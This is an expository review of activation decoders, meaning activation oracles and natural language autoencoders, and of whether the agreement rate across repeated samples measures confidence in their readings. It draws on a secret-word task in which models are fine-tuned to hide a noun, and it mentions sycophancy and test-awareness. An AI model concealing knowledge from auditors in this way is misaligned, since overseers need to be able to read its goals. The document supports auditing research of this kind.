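# Agreement as a measure of confidence in natural-language readings of model activations

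## Activation decoders and how their readings go wrong

An activation decoder is a language model that takes in another language model's internal activations and describes them in ordinary language. Researchers build decoders to find out what a model represents but does not write, such as concealed information, a guess about the user, or the possibility that it is being tested. A decoder's descriptions, or readings, are fluent whether or not the activations support them, and they include no reliable sign of how far to trust them. One possible remedy is to check whether the readings agree when researchers sample the answer many times, reword the question, or move to a neighbouring word or layer. How well this can work depends on how decoders produce their readings and how those readings fail.

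### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every token position using information from earlier positions. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Qwen3-8B, an open model used in much of the work on decoders, has 36 layers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,600 activations.

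Because information flows forward through the text, the activation at a full stop near the end of a paragraph can hold a lot about the whole paragraph. It can also hold information that isn't in the paragraph, such as what the model has inferred about the writer or how it will continue the text.

The model under study is called the target model. Older tools for examining its activations give limited output. A linear probe, a small classifier fitted to activations, returns a score for one property the researcher chose in advance. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an intermediate vector and returns a few likely next tokens. Researchers cannot use either tool to answer questions it was not built for.

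### Activation oracles

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) defined the task of answering open-ended questions about activations and fine-tuned a decoder to do it. No one has a collection of activations with correct descriptions attached, so they made their own training data by prompting the target model to have a known property, a method they describe in the conference version of the paper (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026). They placed an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" before a question such as "What color is the sky?" and recorded the model's activations. A stronger model then wrote question-and-answer pairs about the result, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate." The decoder, a copy of the target model, learned to give the answer from the activations. For part of the data, the researchers gave it only the activations over the question about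 the sky, because it could otherwise have read the answer from the words of the instruction.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) widened the training and introduced the name "activation oracle" for a decoder trained to answer any question a researcher asks about a set of activations. Its prompt contains the number of the layer the activations came from, then one placeholder token for each activation (in practice, a question mark), and then the question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

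The activations enter at the placeholders. The oracle processes its own prompt as far as its second layer, and at each placeholder position the software then changes the oracle's vector **h** to

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \|\mathbf{h}\| \cdot \frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

where **v** is the activation from the target model and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Dividing **v** by its length leaves only its direction. Multiplying by the length of **h** then stretches that direction to match the vector already in place, which is why Karvonen and colleagues call the injection norm-matched. The oracle therefore receives the direction of the target's activation but not its original size. Pan and colleagues had overwritten **h** instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that at the second layer, the vectors at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during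 training. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, write the same formula with a coefficient in front of the added term, normally 1, which sets the strength of the injection.

The training mix has about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle has to reproduce the tokens just before or just after the activations it receives. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, covering topics such as whether a statement is true or what tense a sentence is in. The remaining 64,000 come from Pan and colleagues' data and concern instructions given to the target model. None of the activations come from a model fine-tuned to hide something, although the developers later tested the oracles on such models.

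### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduces the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a decoder whose main training needs no questions or labelled answers. An NLA is a pair of models. The verbalizer takes one activation, inserted into its prompt where the vector for a word would normally go, and writes a description of four or five short passages. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the original activation from that description alone. Both start as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor has its later layers removed.

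Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation *h* and the rebuilt one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2\,\right]$$

Here *z* is a description sampled from the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict true activations from descriptions. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the true activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect recovery. Their NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

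This objective doesn't require the description to be true or readable. In early runs that went straight to reinforcement learning, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, training the verbalizer and reconstructor on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and later penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of those summaries. They give Opus 4.5 only the text and ask it to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where the text stops. So the verbalizer first learns from another model's guesses about what goes on inside a model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces biases they have not measured.

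The verbalizer's prompt is the same for every activation and contains no question about the subject matter. This makes an NLA less convenient for an auditor with a specific question, but what it mentions is stronger evidence. If a researcher asks an oracle whether the model represents the user as a Russian speaker, the question may have suggested the answer. An NLA's prompt doesn't mention Russian, so it can't have suggested Russian to the verbalizer.

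### How readings fail

A reading is one answer or description that a decoder gives for an activation. The most conspicuous failure is confabulation, where the decoder states an invented detail as fact. For a prompt containing a couplet about a man, a carrot and a hungry rabbit, an NLA description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which is not in the prompt. Often the description gets the theme right but invents a detail. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, an NLA may name a king whom the text never mentions. Oracles confabulate too. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the released oracles for Qwen3 models. Their longer post on the experiments includes a case where the target model was counting circular arrangements of plates, but the oracle's answer was about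 arranging the letters of BANANA.

The evidence on whether NLA training makes confabulation worse is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the text were common but that their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with the open models Qwen, Gemma and Apertus, the standard recipe adds more unsupported details over time, even as the descriptions become more useful for predicting what the model will do. Both findings may be correct, since the studies used different target models and different methods of scoring claims. Neither is evidence that more training of the same kind would fix the problem.

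Vagueness is nearly the opposite failure. A vague reading is so general that no fact about the target model could show it to be mistaken, so it does not count as wrong, but an auditor cannot use it. In one of Jakkli and colleagues' examples, the target was working through a puzzle about truth-tellers and liars, and the oracle gave the gist of the puzzle without identifying what the target was unsure about. The researchers found such answers common, and the oracle tended to confabulate when they pushed it to be specific.

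In text inversion, the decoder reconstructs the words near the activation and answers from them, without using anything else the activation holds. The answer may well be correct. Suppose that a model writes about modular arithmetic, hesitates, and starts again. If an oracle then reports that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, it may have recovered something about the model's state, or only the words the model wrote. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that this makes oracles hard to evaluate, since text inversion can score as well as an oracle that works as intended. Training encourages text inversion, because six in ten examples reward the oracle for reproducing neighbouring tokens. NLAs are only partly exposed to this problem. Their descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word, but at fewer than 500 tokens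 they are often too short to quote all of it.

A decoder can also answer while barely using the activation, because it is a capable language model with its own knowledge, and usually a copy of the target. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that when a decoder knows something the target doesn't, it tends to answer from its own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues had the same problem with Chinese models that avoid politically sensitive subjects. Their oracle correctly answered that the target was withholding information about such a subject, but it had the same training as the target and could have given that answer without the activation. The wording of the question can also lead to wrong answers. The oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested often replied "secret" when asked "What is the secret word in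 this text?" Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who also turned some of their NLAs into question-answering oracles, found the oracles' inventions harder to recognize as false than those of the NLAs, because the question gives the decoder something to build a plausible story around.

### What a reading can be false of

A reading can be wrong about the input text, the activation, or the model's computation, and it can be wrong about one but right about another. In Anthropic's testing, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions of its activations referred to Russian long before the reply began, and before anything in the prompt gave a plausible reason for it. The claim "the user's first language is Russian" had no support in the text, but it seems to have been right about the model, because the researchers later found faulty training data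 that paired English translations of foreign-language prompts with replies in the original language.

A decoder can also infer something that the target model has not. In a blog post about activation oracles, Anthropic describes a target model that has picked up several facts about a user but has not combined them to conclude that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict demographics might draw that conclusion itself. Its reading would be true of the user, and the clues would be present in the activation.

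Claims about the input text are easy to check because the auditor has the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model extract the checkable claims from NLA descriptions and compare them with the source. Their findings on confabulation cover only these claims. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, acknowledges that NLAs could also invent claims about the model's internal reasoning, which would be harder to catch.

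Whether a claim is true of an activation depends on what information the vector contains. For a property chosen in advance, researchers can train a probe on labelled examples and see whether it recovers the property. An NLA's description can also be checked by rebuilding the activation from it, since a description that succeeds must contain some of the activation's information, but this is a weak test of any single claim. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took descriptions from a released NLA for the model Qwen-2.5-7B and replaced claims, one at a time, with false alternatives. The replacement made a detectable difference to the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. Dingeto treats this figure as a lower bound, because the reconstruction is not very sensitive to small edits even when the information is there. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*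 (2026) reports a similar result. The true account of an activation beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat fluent alternatives with one, two or four claims falsified only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A description can therefore identify the activation it came from and still get details wrong.

Claims about computation concern what the model does with the information. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) treats intervention as the best available way to test them. The researcher changes the internal state and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. The paper's example is a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Earlier researchers had found an internal feature for Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin", and when they replaced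 it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a comparable test on the rabbit couplet, where the NLA indicated that the model had settled on "rabbit" as the rhyme before writing the second line. They edited the description to refer to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. This made the line end in "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time.

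Even a successful intervention leaves some doubt about what an internal state represents. NLA descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 mention testing more often when researchers push the model's activations towards the idea of being tested, and less often when they push them away from it. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. But they object that it might represent artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting rather than a belief about being tested, because either kind of state would respond to the intervention in the same way. Researchers can therefore partly check claims about computation, which are the claims auditors most want to rely on, but each one needs a separate experiment.

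### The secret-word task

To test whether a confidence score picks out wrong readings, researchers need many readings that they can clearly mark right or wrong. Most of the direct evidence on oracles comes from a single task that provides them. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task, which is based on the party game Taboo. The researchers fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, each on conversations in which the assistant gives hints about one common English noun. The noun never appears in the training conversations or the prompt, so the model has to work it out from the hints it learns to give. The model also learns never to write the noun.

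Such a test is only useful if the model has acquired the word. In a later paper with a similar set-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) asked their models to pick any word and give hints about it, and the models consistently picked their own secret word. They also note, as a weakness of the game, that a reader can sometimes guess the word from the hints.

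Karvonen and colleagues turned the game into a test for oracles. They send the target model a message such as "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", record its activations, and ask the oracle for the secret word. Torrielli and colleagues expanded this into a benchmark with 20 words, 100 messages to the target and three phrasings of the question to the oracle, which gives 6,000 samples for each oracle and method. They take activations from the last ten token positions of the message, before the target has replied, so the oracle has no hints.

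The program grades each answer by finding the first of the 20 candidate words in the oracle's output and checking whether it is the right one, so no human or model has to judge whether an answer is close enough. An output that contains none of the words counts as wrong. The design also controls for two of the failures described above. Text inversion cannot produce a correct answer, because the secret word is not in the text. The oracle also cannot do well from its own knowledge or the wording of the question, because without the activations its input would be identical for all 20 words and it could be right at most one time in twenty. Torrielli and colleagues recorded accuracies between 17% and 65%, depending on the oracle and the method, which leaves plenty of right and wrong answers to compare. The other tests that Karvonen and colleagues used are less suitable. The oracle is nearly always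 right on one and seldom right on another, and a third needs a language model as grader.

The task can be graded exactly, but it covers only single nouns that researchers planted on purpose, whereas an auditor would ask an open question about an unknown goal. When the oracle fails to name the word that the target learned, the grade also doesn't show whether the oracle misread the activations or the activations it received didn't contain the word.

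Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the word in 21% of cases in their main comparison, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Its wrong answers came in the same plain sentences as its right ones. They list this as a limitation and explain that, because they did not train the oracle to express uncertainty, it "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low".

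## What agreement measures and what a confidence score must do

Correct and incorrect readings can be worded equally plainly, so an auditor needs a confidence score for each one. The requirements for that score depend on how it will be used. A monitoring pipeline might act on every reading that scores above 0.8, in which case a score of 0.8 has to mean that about 80% of readings with that score are correct. An auditor searching for an unknown objective might instead check readings by hand, starting with the most confident. Torrielli and colleagues argue that a good ordering then matters more than an accurate probability.

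### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. Discrimination is the tendency of correct answers to get higher confidence than incorrect ones. A score can have either without the other. If a decoder gives every reading a confidence of 40%, and 40% of its readings are correct, the score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help an auditor choose which readings to believe.

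The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort *N* readings into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and average the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin *b* by the number of readings in it, $n_b$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

For discrimination they use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence, $c^+$, than a randomly chosen incorrect one, $c^-$, with ties counting half:

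$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c^+ = c^-)$$

The decoder that always gives 40% puts every answer in one bin, where its confidence equals its accuracy, so its ECE is 0. Every comparison between a correct and an incorrect answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the value for a score with no signal.

The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct reading and 0 for an incorrect one:

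$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The table below compares three invented scores for a decoder that is right 40% of the time. Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score, and higher is better for AUROC.

| Confidence attached to readings | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% on every reading | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 97% on right ones, 92% on wrong ones | 0.54 | 1 | 0.51 |
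| 90% on right ones, 10% on wrong ones | 0.10 | 1 | 0.01 |

The score in the middle row separates right from wrong perfectly, but anyone who took its values literally would accept every reading. A researcher with some labelled readings can correct this by fitting a function that turns the raw confidence into a realistic one. Poor discrimination is harder to fix, because an increasing function leaves the order of the readings unchanged. When Torrielli and colleagues rescaled the confidence that the Qwen3-8B oracle states in words, its ECE fell from 0.58 to about 0.01. The AUROC of the original score was 0.52, so the rescaled score was accurate on average but nearly useless for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

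An auditor who discards readings below some threshold *τ* needs two more quantities. Coverage is the share of readings kept, and precision is the share of the kept readings that are correct:

$$\mathrm{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : c_i \ge \tau\}}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{precision}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : c_i \ge \tau,\; y_i = 1\}}{\#\{i : c_i \ge \tau\}}$$

For the secret-word task in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per item and kept the items on which at least 80% agreed. This gave a precision of 94.3% at a coverage of 19.4%, so the filter keeps 194 of every 1,000 items, and 183 of those are right. Without the filter, the oracle is right on 466 of every 1,000 items (46.6%), so the filter also discards about 280 correct answers.

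### The agreement rate

To compute an agreement rate, a researcher puts the same question about the same activation to the decoder *k* times, with some randomness in the sampling, and reduces each output to a short answer $a_i$. The agreement rate is the share of the most common answer:

$$A = \max_a \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

The bracket equals 1 when sample *i* gives answer *a* and 0 otherwise. If 15 of 20 samples give "moon", the agreement rate is 0.75.

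The result depends on the rule for deciding whether two outputs give the same answer. When an output contains none of the 20 candidate words, Torrielli and colleagues take its first word as the answer. Under this rule, an oracle that keeps replying "secret" has high agreement, and so would one whose replies all began with "The" and then named different words from outside the list.

Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the decoder gives answer *a* to this question about this activation, in any wording. As the number of samples grows, *A* approaches the probability of the decoder's most likely answer. Counting samples has an advantage over reading off the probability of one string, because "moon" and "The word is moon" count as the same answer. But *A* does not depend on whether that answer is true. Torrielli and colleagues describe the agreement rate as an estimate of how likely a new sample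 is to repeat the most common answer. The rate is calibrated only if that likelihood happens to match how often the decoder is correct.

Agreement depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the decoder's probabilities before it draws each token. If three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 at temperature 1, the most likely answer has a probability of 0.82 at temperature 0.5 and 0.46 at temperature 2. The activation and the most likely answer are the same at every temperature, so that answer's chance of being true does not change. Researchers can choose a temperature at which agreement matches accuracy on labelled examples, but the match is then a result of the tuning.

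Agreement does limit one thing. Suppose that exactly one answer, *a*\*, is true. The probability that a single sample is wrong is 1 − *p*(*a*\*), and since no answer is more probable than the favourite,

$$1 - \max_a p(a) \;\le\; 1 - p(a^*)$$

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) derive a general form of this inequality for language models in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*. Low agreement guarantees that many samples are wrong, but high agreement can occur whether most samples are right or wrong. If the favourite has a probability of 0.3, at least 70% of samples must be wrong, although the favourite may still be the true answer. If the favourite has a probability of 0.95, the true answer may have a probability of 0.95, or it may have 0.05 or less.

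The inequality also requires a single true answer. Tomov and colleagues give the example of asking which ocean borders the USA. Samples can split between the Pacific and the Atlantic and all be correct. Many open-ended questions about an activation, such as "What is the model thinking about?", may also have several true answers, so low agreement on them doesn't necessarily indicate error.

In ordinary language models, the probability of the favourite answer can differ greatly from its accuracy. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions with four options. When at least 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The data came from 53 participants in a university course, who wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model version. Ding's smaller rerun with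 a fixed version and prompt showed the same overconfidence.

### Sampling noise and small samples

With a finite number of samples, the agreement rate is itself uncertain. If the decoder gives its favourite answer with probability *p*, the share of *k* independent samples that contain it has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}$$

For *p* = 0.75, the standard error is about 0.10 with 20 samples and 0.14 with 10. Two readings with measured rates of 0.70 and 0.80 from 20 samples each may therefore have the same true rate. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and the decoder has to generate each one separately.

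Sampling noise matters most near a threshold. Suppose an auditor keeps a reading only if at least eight of ten samples agree. If the most likely answer has a 0.75 chance of appearing in each sample, the reading passes slightly more than half the time, and if that chance is 0.6, it still passes about one time in six.

Small samples also inflate the score. The agreement rate is the share of samples that give the most common answer, so chance repetitions raise it. It can never be lower than 1/*k*, which is one third for three samples, even if all three answers differ. If a decoder has learned nothing from the activation and picks uniformly at random among 20 words, each answer has a true probability of 0.05, but the expected agreement rate is 0.38 with three samples and about 0.16 with 20.

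This inflation hurts calibration more than ranking, because it raises the scores of most readings together. When Torrielli and colleagues used only the first three of their 20 samples for Qwen3-8B, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.24, while AUROC fell only from 0.83 to 0.81. Part of the rise in ECE occurs because the most common of three answers is correct less often than the most common of 20.

The number of possible answers also sets a floor on agreement. On a yes-or-no question, agreement cannot fall below one half, and a decoder that answers at random will average about 0.59 over 20 samples. An agreement rate of 0.6 therefore means almost nothing on a yes-or-no question but is substantial on one with thousands of possible answers.

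### The argument from agreement

Since agreement measures only how strongly a decoder favours an answer, using it as evidence takes a further argument. The reasoning comes from ordinary language models, where researchers often sample several answers and take the majority. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, states the assumption behind that practice: an unsure model gives different answers on different samples, so agreement is evidence of correctness. Applied to decoders, the argument runs as follows:

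- An informative activation narrows the decoder's answers.
- An uninformative activation leaves them spread out.
- So when the answers agree, the activation probably supports the reading.

The conclusion is about probability, and Bayes' rule shows how much each premise contributes. Let *H* stand for high agreement and *S* for an activation that supports the decoder's favourite answer:

$$P(S \mid H) = \frac{P(H \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(H \mid S)\,P(S) + P(H \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)}$$

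Suppose that 40% of activations support the favourite answer and that 60% of those produce high agreement. If 5% of the unsupported cases also produce high agreement, then the answer has support in 89% of high-agreement cases. If 40% of the unsupported cases do, the figure drops to 50%. If 60% do, it drops to 40%, the same as the rate of support among all activations.

The damage is smaller when informative activations fail to narrow the answers. If 5% of unsupported cases agree, as before, but the share of supported cases that agree falls from 60% to 30%, the auditor keeps 15% of all readings instead of 27%. Of the kept readings, 80% still have support. The main loss is in coverage. The reliability of the remaining readings depends much more on what the decoder does when the activation carries little information.

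#### When an informative activation should narrow the answers

An informative activation narrows the answers only if the decoder can use the information and the question elicits it. Training can remove the decoder's ability to use it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that were trained on activations from models with hidden knowledge and developed blind spots for particular concepts instead of becoming better at reading them.

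The information can also affect the decoder without showing up in its sampled answers. For cases in which none of 20 samples named the secret word, Torrielli and colleagues had the oracle score each of the 20 candidate words directly. The top-scoring word was correct about a quarter of the time, compared with one time in twenty for guessing. In free text, the probability had gone to generic replies such as "secret" and "password". The scattered or irrelevant samples in these cases were a poor guide to what the activation contained.

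#### When an uninformative activation should leave them spread

The premise that an uninformative activation produces varied answers holds only if the decoder doesn't strongly favor one answer. Decoders are language models, which usually favor some answers over others. When the activation contains nothing useful, the wording of the question and the decoder's training determine the answer, perhaps almost completely. A decoder with a strong default answer will then give that answer repeatedly, producing high agreement because the activation is uninformative.

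In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle to predict the target's answers to arithmetic problems. It produced "10" and "12" for every problem, including one whose answer was −8369. They note that the right number might have ranked high among the oracle's possible answers, but they did not test this rigorously.

Defaults can be especially misleading on yes-or-no questions. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. When the task was to detect sycophancy, where a model shifts its answer towards what the user wants, the original oracle's accuracy was 50%. Yet the gap between its internal scores for "Yes" and "No" separated sycophantic from ordinary cases with an AUROC of 0.83. The activation therefore influenced the oracle, but not enough to change its answer. If an oracle's preference for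 "No" were strong enough, repeated sampling would give high agreement on both sycophantic and ordinary cases.

Confidence can also come from the decoder's knowledge of the world. One test that Li and colleagues examined asks for facts such as the currency of the United States. A decoder that recovers only the words "United States" from the activation can supply "dollar" itself, and will probably do so in every sample. The answer is true, and the activation supports part of it, but the agreement on "dollar" is not evidence that the target model represented the currency. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) argue that the encoded information is hard to separate from the decoder's prior knowledge because the decoder reads the activation and answers the question in a single step. Their alternative first turns the activation into text without access to the question,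 then has a separate model answer from that text alone.

Researchers can test for a default answer by removing the activation and comparing the results, which Jakkli and colleagues recommend as a standard check in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. If the oracle gives the same answer equally often without the activation, the agreement rate is no evidence about the target. The secret-word task still needs this check. Its design limits accuracy without activations to one in twenty, but an oracle could still agree with itself completely by replying "secret" 20 times out of 20.

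Another test looks only at wrong answers and asks how often they coincide. Althoubi defines a collision index for a question with *n* wrong samples, of which $n_a$ give the particular wrong answer *a*:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

*C* is the chance that two wrong samples drawn at random are the same. If eight wrong samples are all different, *C* is 0. If five are the same and the other three all differ, it is 0.36, and if all eight match, it is 1. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so *C* is always 1.

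Althoubi computed the index for two sizes of Qwen3, with step-by-step reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8B model on a set of mathematics problems. Each model had the same weights in both modes, so researchers cannot measure the spread of a model's errors once and assume it stays the same. For decoders, the spread may vary with the question, the temperature and the kind of activation.

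*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model repeats in every sample, even if the wording changes. In the extreme case where every wrong answer in a test is a self-consistent error, they all have an agreement rate of 1. Correct answers can at best tie with them, so the AUROC of agreement cannot exceed 0.5, however many samples the researcher draws.

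### The decoder's uncertainty and the target's

Even when the argument holds, agreement reflects the decoder's uncertainty about what an activation contains, which can be higher or lower than the target model's uncertainty about its task. In one case from *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the target had reached two conflicting results, 168 and 840, and had not determined which was correct. A decoder that could easily read this uncertainty might answer "Is the model unsure?" with "Yes" in all 20 samples, so agreement would be high even though the target was unsure.

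The secret-word task has the opposite pattern. Each target model has learned to hint at its word without ever writing it, but oracles often fail to name the word. An oracle's answers can vary on this task because it reads the activations poorly, even when the target model is not uncertain.

For some questions, the agreement rate can reflect either the target's uncertainty or the decoder's. Suppose the target is evenly divided between 168 and 840, and a researcher asks which result it will settle on. A good decoder might name each number in half of its samples, giving an agreement rate of about 0.5. A decoder that had recovered both numbers from the text and was guessing between them would have the same rate. Asking directly about the target's uncertainty avoids this ambiguity, but decoders may not answer such questions well. Jakkli and colleagues questioned an oracle at points where the target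 was about to abandon a line of reasoning. They graded only about 10% of the oracle's answers as both correct and specific, and about 5% after removing cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text.

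## Asking the same question many times

The simplest way to measure a decoder's agreement is to repeat one question about one set of activations, varying only the random draws. Torrielli and colleagues call this the temperature bootstrap, although it is unrelated to the statistical bootstrap, which resamples data to estimate a standard error. On the secret-word task, they record the target model's activations once and have the oracle answer the same question *k* times, normally 20, at a sampling temperature *T*. A program then reduces each answer to one word and reports the most common word as the reading, with its agreement rate as the confidence.

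Torrielli and colleagues show two readings of a model that was hiding the word "blue". The correct reading had an agreement rate of 75% (15 of 20 samples), and the incorrect one had a rate of 10% (2 of 20).

### Results on four oracles

The latest version of the study covers four oracles, but many summaries still repeat figures from the first version, which covered two. Karvonen and colleagues released the oracles for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the one for Gemma-3-27B came from the wider research community, and Torrielli and colleagues trained the one for Qwen3.6-27B themselves. The study compares agreement with four other confidence scores: the probability of the written answer, the confidence the oracle states as a number, its preference among five confidence labels, and a direct scoring of the 20 candidate words.

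Agreement is much the most expensive of the five, since the benchmark's 6,000 samples, with 20 answers each, require 120,000 generations for every oracle and temperature. At temperature 1, which leaves the oracle's own probabilities unchanged, the results were as follows:

| Oracle | Accuracy of the most common answer | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.2% | 0.057 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22.5% | 0.147 | 0.851 |
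| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 0.177 | 0.724 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.9% | 0.134 | 0.887 |

Agreement clearly helps predict correctness on all four oracles, but the agreement rate is less reliable as the probability that an answer is correct. An auditor can use it as a rough estimate of that probability only on Qwen3-8B, where agreement and accuracy differ by about 6 percentage points on average. On the other three oracles, the average gap is 13 to 18 points.

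An oracle's accuracy doesn't determine how well agreement predicts its errors. The oracles for Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-2-9B are right about equally often, but their AUROCs differ by almost 0.13.

Taking the most common of 20 answers also does little for accuracy, though the 19 extra generations do provide a confidence score. When the oracles wrote a single answer, choosing the most probable token at each step, they were right 41.4%, 23.4%, 21.7% and 43.3% of the time, in the order of the table. Each figure is within about 1.2 points of the vote's accuracy.

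The standard errors on these results are small, between 0.004 and 0.008, but they come from resampling the 6,000 samples as if each were independent. Each secret word is shared by 300 samples, and some words are much harder than others. The Qwen3-8B oracle's most common answer was right 83% of the time for "moon" and 12% for "rock". The Gemma-2-9B oracle got "wave" and "song" wrong in all 300 samples of each. The results are therefore precise for these 20 words but less certain to hold for other words.

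### Choosing the temperature

Since raising the temperature lowers the agreement rate, it also changes the calibration. Torrielli and colleagues measured the effect on ECE with 20 samples per reading:

| Temperature | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.334 | 0.479 | 0.613 | 0.453 |
| 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.327 | 0.480 | 0.362 |
| 0.7 | 0.097 | 0.218 | 0.338 | 0.260 |
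| 1.0 | **0.057** | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.134 |
| 1.3 | 0.076 | 0.125 | 0.079 | **0.117** |
| 1.5 | 0.083 | 0.103 | 0.054 | 0.131 |
| 1.75 | not run | 0.097 | **0.040** | not run |
| 2.0 | not run | **0.077** | 0.050 | not run |

The best temperature, in bold, ranges from 1.0 to at least 2.0, where the error on Qwen3.6-27B was still falling. It varies because a calibrated score has to average out to the oracle's accuracy. An oracle that is right 22% of the time needs enough randomness to bring its average agreement down to about 22%, while one that is right 40% of the time only has to bring it down to about 40%. The temperature needed also depends on how sharply the oracle concentrates its probability on one answer, so accuracy alone doesn't predict it. Gemma-3-27B has the most accurate oracle of the four but needs a higher temperature than Qwen3-8B.

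High temperatures can reduce accuracy. On Qwen3.6-27B, the accuracy of the most common answer falls from 23.3% at a temperature of 0.3 to 17.2% at 2.0, so about a quarter of the correct readings are lost at the best-calibrated setting. Ranking can also get worse. Between temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5, the same oracle's ECE improves from 0.327 to 0.103, but its AUROC falls from 0.864 to 0.812. An auditor who only wants to know which readings to check first would do better with the lower temperature on this oracle, even though the agreement rates there are far too high to read as probabilities. On Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, the higher temperature improves both measures.

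#### Tuning on labelled words

To choose a temperature, an auditor needs some readings whose correct answers are known. The rule that Torrielli and colleagues propose is to pick the temperature at which the average agreement rate on those readings, $\bar{A}_T$, comes closest to the accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}_T$:

$$T^* = \arg\min_T \bigl|\bar{A}_T - \mathrm{acc}_T\bigr|$$

The rule makes sense because the ECE can never be smaller than this gap. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the gap but not in the ECE, so closing the gap doesn't guarantee good calibration. Agreement might still be too high on some readings and too low on others, which may be why no temperature brings the ECE on Gemma-3-27B below 0.117.

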